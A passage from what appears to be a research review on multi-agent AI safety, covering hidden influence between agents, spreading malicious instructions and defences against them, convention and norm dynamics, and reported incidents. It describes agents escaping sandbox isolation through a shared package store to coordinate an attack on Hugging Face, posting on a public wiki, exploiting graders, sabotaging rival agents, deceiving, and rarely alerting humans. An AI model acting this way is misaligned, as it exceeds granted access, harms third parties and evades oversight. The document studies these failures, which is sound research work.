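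A filter that searched the messages for lions would have found nothing. But an attentive reader would have found it odd that agents were urging one another to love a number, so the attempt at influence was easier to detect in the messages than its effect.

Similar hidden influence can pass through training data. A firm might train its agents on text written by a partner's agents and pass on a preference that the text never mentions. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that this transfer is noisy: when the original model's preference came from a prompt, meaningful transfer occurred in only one of four models tested. The researchers then developed a more reliable method. Firms that train on each other's logs have some reason to check for this, though simple preferences such as a favourite animal are much easier to transfer and measure than a business strategy.

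### Agents from different developers

Separate firms often use models from different developers, which should make it harder for hidden influence to spread between them. Weckbecker and colleagues explain that the link between a number and an animal is specific to a model. An agent running a different model may pick up the enthusiasm for the number without any change in its favourite animal. It could still pass the number on to an agent whose model has the link, so an unaffected agent would not necessarily break the chain. Weckbecker and colleagues did not test chains that mixed different models.

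Open persuasion spreads more easily between different models. The action texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved on Claude Haiku usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash, a model from a different company. Resistant models reduce spread, but how much depends on which agents meet. Suppose a meeting has a 50% chance of infecting a susceptible agent, and half of all agents are immune. If agents meet at random, an infected agent needs more than four meetings to cause more than one new infection on average, compared with more than two if no agents were immune.

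However, agents in different firms do not mix at random. If all the supplier's agents run on a susceptible model and all the retailer's run on an immune one, half the population is immune, but an instruction can still spread within the supplier just as it did before. The retailer's agents would help only if they warned the supplier's agents, as some agents did in the experiments. Mixing models within each firm would slow contagion more than having each firm choose a different model, though it has the same extra costs as other software diversity.

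Mixing models does not reliably remove shared biases either. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) found that bias still grew as agents on different models built on one another's answers, and concluded, "Model diversity alone is not a solution." Bias grew less than in one of the two single-model systems but more than in the other, so mixing was an improvement only over the worse one.

How agents are connected may matter as much as which models they run on. Agents became more suspicious when they thought that messages came from a social network, but they often acted on an unsafe plan when it appeared in their own history. If two firms exchange clearly labelled messages, their agents keep some of that suspicion. If the firms merge their systems and let agents take over one another's unfinished work, the labels disappear and a plan from the other firm's agent looks like the agent's own. No experiment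 has compared these two arrangements directly, and results from one layout may not carry over to another. *architecture matters for multi agent security* tested misuse across six models and found that the safest arrangement of agents in one environment was the riskiest in another.

### What resistance costs in cooperation

A purchasing agent that ignored every outside message would be immune to this spread, but it couldn't buy anything. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski et al., 2025) measured this trade-off between security and usefulness in a simulated research laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents had started work, the researchers sent one of them a malicious instruction designed to make the group sabotage the laboratory. The agents mostly passed it on in their own words. Without any defence, the sabotage failed in 76.7% of simulations.

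As defences, Peigné and colleagues tried both a safety instruction in the system prompt and a "vaccine", an invented memory of safely handling an unrelated malicious request. Each had a passive version, which encouraged agents to refuse, and an active version, which also encouraged them to stop the instruction from spreading. In a separate test, the researchers measured how often agents complied with unusual but harmless requests.

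| Defence | Simulations without sabotage | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions made agents reject many harmless requests, while the vaccines gave similar protection without a measurable increase in such rejections. An example of a suspicious request apparently taught agents to tell harmful requests from harmless ones better than a general instruction to be careful did. These results are averages, and models differed widely. One version of GPT-4o accepted 91.7% of harmless requests without a defence and only 16.7% with the active instruction. On GPT-3.5, both instructions made sabotage more likely. On GPT-4o mini, the passive vaccine gave no protection.

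All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation. Still, the results raise the question of whether the warning that protected agents so well in Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests would also disrupt ordinary teamwork, which they did not test. Under the warning, agents must refuse any request to do something and pass it on, but legitimate businesses make such requests all the time. If the supplier discovers a contaminated batch, its sales agent will ask the retailer's agent to stop selling the batch and to tell every other branch to do the same. An agent that followed the warning literally would refuse. Before relying on such a warning, the two firms would need to send their agents both genuine recalls and malicious instructions, and count how often the agents refuse the recalls or follow the malicious instructions.

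## What happened when agents meant to be isolated found each other

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI systems can exploit flaws in software. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a virtual computer closed off from the others, and OpenAI meant it to work alone. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, but about 1,200 found one another through a service they shared, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

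The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with an archive of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents’ reasoning and actions. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day.

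### A package store becomes a message board

The sandboxes shared a store of software packages that agents could download. According to OpenAI's technical report, the store existed partly so that sandboxes would not have to contact public sites directly. It also showed each agent traces of what others had downloaded. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed these traces and left a request for help where the others would see it. Other agents soon found the request and began to post too. Like the freight company's booking form in the earlier example, the store let agents communicate even though its operator did not see it as a channel.

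Agents had used the store this way before. During a training run in May, one left a note asking for a missing file, and more notes followed. Heavy use by agents made the store fail on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes. One OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the failure did not realise how significant the messages were. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day agents had started two new boards. The agent that started the larger board didn't know about the other one. Erasing the notes achieved little because the agents still shared the store and still tended to write in it.

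### How quickly newcomers joined

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. These agents were a small share of those OpenAI launched, at most about 6% if it launched 20,000 or more.

Growth was uneven. The group grew from one agent to 53 in three hours, doubling about every half hour on average. At the pace of the next three hours, doubling would have taken nearly six hours. Wijk and colleagues link much of the later growth to new sets of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. The group's size therefore seems to have depended heavily on how many new agents arrived, as with repeated introductions of a species. A reproduction number would be hard to define here, because one message on a board can reach any number of later readers.

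The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a wider effort to get round the test's limits. To help with this, agents hoped to find clues about how OpenAI graded them. Early on 11 July, one agent posted that it had found a way in, and another confirmed it. Within hours, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. By that afternoon, about 60% of the traffic on the board concerned the attack. New agents that arrived during this time joined almost at once.

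Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the group's agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The episode therefore gives little evidence about whether such a group would have stopped by itself.

### Division of labour and invented rules

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder, but OpenAI allowed it to do much more work. The founder sent it a file of findings. The newcomer reasoned that agents were duplicating too much work and began handing out assignments. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and some recipients passed parts of their work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

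Nobody gave this agent authority, and it could not force anyone to obey. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares such groups to those people form after disasters, where some participants temporarily direct others without holding any rank. But persuasion could be strong. Coordinators had recruiters look for agents with little budget left and ask them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One agent agreed, then tried to delay for two hours. After another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds", the first agent apparently went ahead.

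Agents named an owner for shared files and posted HOLD, STOP or VETO to avoid interfering with one another's work, though some agents ignored holds. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner did not answer. A teammate looked up how agents had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent announced a riskier step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections.

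The spread of mailboxes shows how a convention could catch on. A mailbox is useful only if others write to it, and the first one, created on the evening of 9 July, received nothing. About five hours later, a second agent reinvented the idea because the main list had become too long to read. It took another five hours for a neighbour to use that mailbox. A few hours after that, an agent found another agent's new mailbox and copied the idea within seven minutes. By the end of 13 July, about 19,500 messages had used mailboxes.

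Anyone could post under any name, so the agents also had to deal with false identities. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some began adding cryptographic signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages, though one agent acted on a signature without checking it. A group of agents that found the board after 13 July picked up the practice from earlier posts.

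The agents were well organised but wrong about their situation. Many had read a public description of the test and told others that the grader would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Simon argues that how well a group coordinates, whether its beliefs are accurate and whether it stays within its authority are separate questions. The agents on this board coordinated fairly well, but their beliefs were inaccurate and they exceeded their authority.

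### A public wiki and shared code repositories

A similar episode had already happened in public. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that between May and early July, agents posted about 18,000 messages under some 3,700 self-given names on DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki. People had edited the site only about twenty times in the previous decade. The agents were allowed to read the web but not to write to it. They shared answers and techniques, much as the agents in July did.

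According to Willison's timeline, about 13,000 of the edits were made in one week in June. When a human moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, agents noticed and made backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI intervened, though there was a final burst in July.

The evidence is thinner than for the July incident. The Nightingale collective, the independent researchers who found the posts in August, could read what agents wrote but had no transcripts of their reasoning, and could not tell whether the tasks belonged to training or testing. According to tbreak, only about half the names suggested a link to OpenAI, though the company has acknowledged the incident. One agent can also use several names, so counting names does not show how many agents there were. Volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least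 14 websites, but Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) notes that most of the finds are small and much of the evidence is unconfirmed.

According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that instances of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Some also used accounts that other agents had created.

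### Why the agents cooperated

OpenAI blames impossible tasks for much of what happened in July. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one that a model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join. Impossible tasks can explain why agents went looking beyond their sandboxes, but not why they answered strangers' requests or gave up their own runs.

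Training better explains that willingness to help. OpenAI trains its models to hand parts of a task to *subagents*, other agents that report back through an official tool, and believes the habit of cooperating carried over to settings without the tool. In one training run it reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The main model also trained during the weeks when agents were using the first board, so it may have learned something more specific than cooperation, namely that shared services are a good place to find other agents.

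The Mythos 5 case suggests that the cause is not unique to OpenAI. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, but this is unconfirmed. If Anthropic doesn't, agents may learn to coordinate this way from ordinary training to complete tasks, which Anderson would find more worrying.

Agents were also influenced to some extent by what their peers did. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a third posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that models often finish an unsafe plan someone else began. But when an AI classifier reviewed 100 agents from the hour when the most agents joined, it found a wish to help peers in only 21, a direct assignment in 25 and an interest in the grader in 97. Peers probably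 influenced many of these 97 indirectly, because posts on the board spread the mistaken belief that made information about the grader so valuable.

Anderson raises the possibility of a selection effect. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for shortcuts, so those that found it may have been unusually willing to join. If so, the 90% figure is weak evidence of how an ordinary purchasing agent would react to the same messages. But selection cannot explain everything, because hundreds of agents that were already on the board switched to the attack on 11 July. Something changed their behaviour after they had found the board, and it may simply have been the news that the attack worked.

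The most plausible account combines these explanations: impossible tasks and selection determined which agents reached the board, training made them ready to cooperate, and messages from peers directed their effort. To measure each factor's effect, researchers would have to show the board to randomly chosen agents, including some with solvable tasks, and vary the content of the messages.

### What the investigators could not examine

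Wijk and colleagues could not run that experiment because they had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. Nearly all their transcripts came from searches for agents that had touched the board or taken part in the intrusion, so they had no comparison group of agents that had done neither. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and what happened after 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

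There was so much material that Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators warn that this may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. The message counts are more reliable than the descriptions of teamwork because they come from the archive and depend less on an AI system's interpretation.

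### Whether agents report misbehaving peers

The investigators found no transcript in which an agent alerted a human, and only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. Some raised problems on the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

A few agents objected. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the others for consent, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped it. OpenAI also describes agents that read the board, judged the activity unethical and left, and some that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But an agent that leaves without posting a warning doesn't help later arrivals, who find messages mainly from the agents that stayed.

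Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind saw far more resistance in an experiment they published in September as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical problems and told them not to cheat. The agents had a public board, private messages and a library that automatically published every accepted solution. In the first 57 minutes, they solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader, others learned from the library how to exploit it, and within 27 minutes they had used it to get credit for the remaining 34.

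*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that nine agents cheated readily, five cheated after hesitating, 24 objected and 62 never noticed the trick. The objectors, nearly two-thirds of the 38 agents that responded to the trick, warned peers, posted public protests, filed complaints or refused to continue. None of this stopped the cheating, because nobody was reading the complaints during the run and agents could not remove false solutions from the library. Each problem also closed once an agent had an accepted solution, so honest agents lost problems to cheats while they were still working. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

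These agents may have objected more often than those in OpenAI's test because they had an official place to complain, and because all of them could see the library, whether or not they had looked for shortcuts. The selection argument and the lack of a reporting route in OpenAI's test would both predict this difference. But the models, tasks and instructions also differed, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. "Objected" is also a broad category. It includes agents that only warned their peers, while some agents that cheated also sent the organisers suggestions for fixing the flaw.

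Other research also suggests that reporting depends heavily on the model and the situation. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* tested whether agents would disclose staged misconduct to outsiders without being told to. Disclosure rates varied widely between model families and were lower when the agents' own task was more complex. The tests did not focus specifically on misconduct by other agents. Still, agents from two connected firms would usually have complex work of their own, so neither firm should count on them to report what the other's agents are doing.

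## Misunderstanding, conflict and the survival of norms after contact

The agents that found each other in OpenAI's test ran mostly on one model and worked on similar tasks, so they had little trouble understanding one another. Agents from two firms have less in common, and each may follow sensible habits yet fail to coordinate with the other, as the two models trained on American and Indian driving rules did. A *convention* is a way of acting that benefits an agent because others act the same way. A *norm* is a shared expectation about how members of a population should act, which they uphold by approval or sanction.

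### Why practice with familiar partners can fail with strangers

Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which copies of one agent practise together. A *cross-play* test instead pairs agents that trained separately. If they score much worse with each other than with their own copies, their success with those copies depended on conventions that the other agents don't share.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers, and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But nothing distinguishes the nine from one another, so agents that trained separately will probably have settled on different ones. When they meet, they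 match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would do far better with the tenth lever, which is worth slightly less but is the only one that both could single out without having trained together.

In the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, *other-play*, agents cannot rely on arbitrary choices. During practice, the software shuffles the labels of interchangeable options differently for each partner. The agent then looks for the strategy with the highest average value of

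J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the pair's score, π₁ and π₂ are the two partners' parts of the strategy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. Under this rule, any of the nine levers averages 1/9 of a point and the tenth averages 0.9. Other-play also raised scores between separately trained agents in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

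Other-play works only if the designers know which options are interchangeable and both sides use it. An other-play agent that always pulls the tenth lever will never match an ordinary self-play agent, which never pulls that lever.

### How language-model agents do with strangers

Two November 2026 studies from the same Oxford laboratory reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether language models are better prepared to deal with unfamiliar agents. They might be, because they learned from much of the same text and can reason about what a partner will do.

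*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses very simple games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by turning on a light, which uses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. The light is better if both know what it means, but they have had no chance to agree on a meaning. Signalling has a higher expected score than the guaranteed 5 points from removing the wall only if Bob reads the light correctly more than 75% of the time.

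Most of the models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that there was no reason to prefer one meaning over the other, then used "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, made the safe choice. GPT-5.2 played worse when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and usually turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw.

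Some agents wrote a program for the game in advance instead of choosing each move. They often matched animals to signals in alphabetical order. That order depends on the language of the instructions, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Katze* (cat) comes after *Hund* (dog) in German.

When given a short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, agents that chose their moves one at a time consistently removed the wall. The instruction lowered the failure rate in five of nine games for GPT-5.2 and in six for Grok 4.1 Fast. But it made agents too cautious in games where they could have built a convention as they played, and it helped agents that wrote programs much less.

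In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave newer models up to two hours to write and refine a program that would play with unknown partners. Each program could practise only with itself. The table shows average scores from the cooking game Overcooked V2, in one kitchen where players have to work out a convention during play.

| How the players were produced | Score with own partner | Score with a separately produced partner |
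|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 194 | −30 |
| Other-play | 175 | −11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 209 | 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 214 | 177 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 214 | 202 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 231 | 218 |

Programs written by different models also worked well together. In every kitchen tested, these pairs outscored separately trained partners from the best earlier method, though weaker models did worse.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In the animal game, Bob gets one signal from the light and no clue to its meaning, while players in a kitchen can watch each other and adjust over many moves. Chirra and colleagues also used newer models and let them test and revise their programs, whereas the earlier programs were first attempts. Because all of this changed at once, better models may explain only part of the improvement. Hayler and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol removed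 the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, so newer models are not always better at noticing that no convention exists.

The agents' objective also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues told models to maximise their score with their own copies, the more capable models scored higher but had a larger gap between their scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners. A retailer that rewards its agents only for working well with each other could therefore make them worse at dealing with a supplier, and a more capable model could widen the gap.

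Written conventions can help a great deal. In Hanabi, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 points when paired with a bot that follows a set of conventions popular among human players. After the model received a description of those conventions, its programs averaged 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot averages when paired with itself. Two firms could exchange such descriptions before they connect their agents, but the agents may also have habits that nobody has noticed or written down.

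Agents may fail to share important information even when they can talk to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, while individual agents held other facts that should have decided the choice. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 discussions. Groups on the other models chose correctly in only 17–36%, although a single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right. So if only the supplier's agents know that a product will soon be discontinued, the retailer's agents could still place a large order for it after a long discussion with them.

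### When agents have incompatible tasks

In all these tests the agents shared a goal. Anthropic also studied what happens when agents cannot all succeed. In each episode, three agents had to rewrite the same Python program on a shared machine, each in a different language. They started with no information about one another, and the researchers watched them for four hours.

Agents running on every model quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program report itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would leave it alone.

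Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. An episode counted as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agents agreed on a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. In many truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

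The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some of its episodes, one agent first won by force and only later reversed this and agreed to a truce. On a live system, the lockout could already have done damage by then.

A truce can also leave users worse off. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to find the best-performing programming language. The Rust agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losers then gave up the tasks their users had set. The program could be in only one language, so some agents had to lose, but none of the users had agreed to decide the matter this way.

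All three agents in an episode ran on the same model, so the experiment shows little about conflicts between agents from different developers. Copies of one model may reach a truce more easily because they consider the same proposals reasonable. In a separate case, Anthropic found that when 30 agents running on one model started a software project together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. If an agent offers a truce to one running on a different model, the other agent might use the pause to lock it out.

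Most business disagreements also leave more room for compromise than a choice between three languages, but a merger could easily produce a similar conflict. Suppose the retailer's maintenance agents are told to store prices with tax and the supplier's are told to store them without it. If both work on the same database, each side will treat the other's corrections as errors and keep reversing them.

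### How much outside contact a convention can survive

Many differences between populations disappear without conflict because one side finds it worthwhile to switch. How soon this happens depends largely on how often the two sides meet.

Suppose the retailer's agents confirm orders among themselves with a single word, while the supplier's agents repeat the quantity and price. Repetition catches more mistakes, so an order is worth a = 2 when both partners use the supplier's convention and b = 1 when both use the retailer's. If they use different conventions, the order stalls and is worth nothing. Let q be the share of a retailer agent's meetings that are with the supplier's agents. The agent earns (1 − q)b on average if it keeps its convention and qa if it switches, so it has no reason to switch as long as

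q ≤ b/(a + b)

In this example, a retailer agent gains by switching alone only if more than one third of its meetings are with outsiders. If the two conventions were equally good, the limit would be one half. The worse convention can therefore survive contact. If 30% of meetings are with outsiders, a retailer agent earns 0.7 by keeping its convention and 0.6 by switching alone, although the retailer agents would each earn 2 if they all switched together.

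Smaller populations reach the limit sooner. Suppose the retailer has 100 agents, the supplier has 400, and all are equally busy. If 10% of the supplier agents' meetings are with the retailer's agents, those meetings make up 40% of the retailer agents' total. That is above the one-third limit, so the retailer's agents would switch, while the supplier's would have no reason to.

Each agent that switches also gives the others more reason to switch. If a fraction s of the retailer's agents has already switched, the others meet the supplier's convention in a share q + (1 − q)s of their meetings. With 20% outside contact, the retailer's convention should be safe, but if more than a sixth of its agents switch for some other reason, perhaps because an engineer changed their instructions, the rest will do better to switch too.

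Costly misunderstandings can protect the worse convention. If a mismatch costs c instead of merely earning nothing, the limit becomes

(b + c)/(a + b + 2c)

As c grows, this threshold approaches one half, no matter how much better the outsiders' convention is. With c = 10, for example, the retailer's agents would keep their one-word confirmations until outside contact reached about 48%.

These limits apply to agents that use one convention with everyone. An agent that can identify its partner could use short confirmations with colleagues and full ones with outsiders. At 40% outside contact, it would earn 1.4 on average, compared with 0.8 if it switched completely and 0.6 if it didn't switch. Language models can easily change style between messages, so clear labels on messages might preserve local conventions better than limits on contact. Labels don't help when agents act through a shared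 record that doesn't show who wrote what.

Conventions may also depend on one another, as species do in microbial communities that merge. Repeating an order catches mistakes only if the recipient compares the repetition with the original. If the retailer's agents copied the repetition but not the comparison, they would gain nothing.

In *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018) simulated two groups of 100 simple learning agents that chose between two equally good ways of acting. When more than 20% of meetings were with the other group, both groups always settled on the same one. Below 20%, they settled on different ones in some runs.

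For equally good conventions, the formula gives a limit of 50%. The simulation does not contradict this, because its agents started without any convention, while the formula applies to a convention that everyone in a group already follows. In the simulation, a chance lead for one convention in one group could influence the other group before it had settled. Yang and colleagues' agents also had supervisors who pooled their experience, which the formula leaves out. So two firms whose agents have long-established conventions might keep them at well over 20% outside contact, while two firms that start new agents after connecting would probably end up with shared ones. Shared conventions are not always welcome, since those about prices can amount to collusion.

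Contact can also preserve differences between groups. *Coexistence of Social Norms based on In- and Out-group Interactions* (Fent, Groeber and Schweitzer, 2007) models agents that benefit from acting like their friends and unlike their adversaries. Depending on the conditions, the population ends up with one norm, two opposing norms or many. Software agents have no obvious reason to differ from other groups, but an operator could give them one, for instance by telling them not to sound like a competitor's agents.

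### How few agents can overturn a convention

The formula assumes that agents calculate averages carefully. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested how language models behave. It repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had each choose a name from a list of ten. Agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they did not. They remembered their last five meetings and did not know that they belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole population agreed on a name by about the fifteenth round.

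The researchers then took populations that had agreed on one of two names and introduced agents that always used the other. The minority needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% (a single agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the name. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%. Populations running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker of the two names even when no such agents were introduced.

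Since both names earned the same reward, agents that compared average rewards would have switched only once more than half of their partners used the new name. Ashery and colleagues' data suggest two reasons why some populations switched much sooner. The first is that agents reacted strongly to recent results. After a single meeting, Llama 3.1 agents kept their name 99.4% of the time if it had worked and dropped it 97.3% of the time if it had failed.

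Populations also developed preferences that single agents lacked. When an agent running Llama 3.1 first chose between Q and M, it picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. By its third meeting it picked M 56.3% of the time, and further meetings pushed populations towards M. A firm that tests one agent at a time therefore cannot tell which conventions its population will keep.

An outside agent with a fixed format resembles a member of the committed minority. If a supplier's order system accepts only one date format, the retailer's agents may start to use that format among themselves, even if few of their messages go to that supplier. The experiment is a limited guide to such cases because its models date from 2024 or earlier and every population ran on a single model. It therefore does not show which population's preference would win if two populations running on different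 models met.

Older conventions may be harder to overturn. In another simulation by Yang and colleagues, 100 agents had already settled on one option when the researchers replaced the 20 best-connected agents with ones that always chose a different option. The remaining agents gradually switched to that option. But changing an established choice generally took more of these fixed agents than steering a new population, and it failed when there were enough options.

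Newcomers are less of a threat if they can adapt. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) gave 12 agents 10 tokens each per round and put them in groups of four, where they could contribute tokens to a group fund. The software multiplied each fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group. An agent therefore got back only 0.4 of each token it contributed, although the group gained. An agent always earns more by keeping its tokens, so contributing depends on a norm, whereas nobody gains by breaking a pure convention alone.

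The researchers then replaced four of the 12 agents with ones that considered half the usual contribution proper. Contributions fell at once, but the newcomers and residents moved closer together over the next five rounds. The gap almost disappeared when the newcomers arrived after 20 rounds, but some of it remained when they arrived after 10, so the longer-established norm recovered better. Discussion between the agents also helped.

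The norm largely survived when newcomers made up a third of the population, while one stubborn agent was enough to overturn a convention in Ashery and colleagues' most fragile case. The comparison is loose because the games and models differed. Muralidharan and colleagues used small models and ten runs per condition. They also asked agents every round what others should contribute. Asking this raised contributions by itself, so the norm was probably stronger than it would have been without the questions.

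### Conduct in a mixed population

Populations of agents built on different models can develop quite different norms before they meet. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), groups of 12 agents decided how much to give to others, who received twice the amount. After each generation, the richer half stayed on, and new agents drew on their strategies. Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative, while GPT-4o agents grew less trusting.

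In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents on different models live together. They ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Agents needed energy to survive, could vote on laws, and had tools for theft, assault and arson, which the rules prohibited. Four towns each ran on a single model. The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two GPT-5-mini and two Claude agents. The table shows the percentage of agents' actions that were thefts, assaults or arson.

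| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violations in its own town | Violations in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the population around it. The largest change was in the Grok agents, which broke the rules about a tenth as often as in their own town, even though two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations.

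The change in the Claude agents has attracted more attention. Emergence AI, which built the simulation, wrote in its announcement, *Emergence World*, that they "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in a mixed population. But according to the paper's figures, the two Claude agents committed only three violations in 8,168 actions. One agent committed all three, stealing twice and assaulting someone once.

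Claude agents committed three violations in the mixed town and none in their own. If the ten agents in the Claude town were as active as the two in the mixed town, the same rate would have produced about 15 violations there, so the difference may be real. But one agent committed all three, and they could easily have been parts of a single quarrel. The Claude agents did better in the mixed town on deception. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town in which an agent begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none. They confirmed no deception by Claude agents in the mixed town, where the same rate would have produced about three or four cases.

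Rule-breaking in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest the population may have developed some restraint. According to the company's announcement, rule-breaking levelled off when seven of the agents died, which could be a simpler explanation. The two accounts also differ on the number of crimes in the mixed town, which was 352 according to the announcement.

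All these figures come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues repeated each setup several times and found similar overall outcomes, but the numbers varied and they make no statistical claims about the models. The models were also cheaper versions, not the developers' best. The mixed town was mixed from the first day, so it does not show what happens when established populations meet. To test that, researchers would have to let two towns develop separately for a week or so and then open a road between them.

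### Whether agents correct one another

A norm also needs members who object when others break it. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched for such objections in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 accounts on Moltbook, the social network for agents. By their count, 18.4% of the posts contained language that could prompt another agent to act, and these posts drew a larger share of warnings than other posts did. Insults were rare in both groups.

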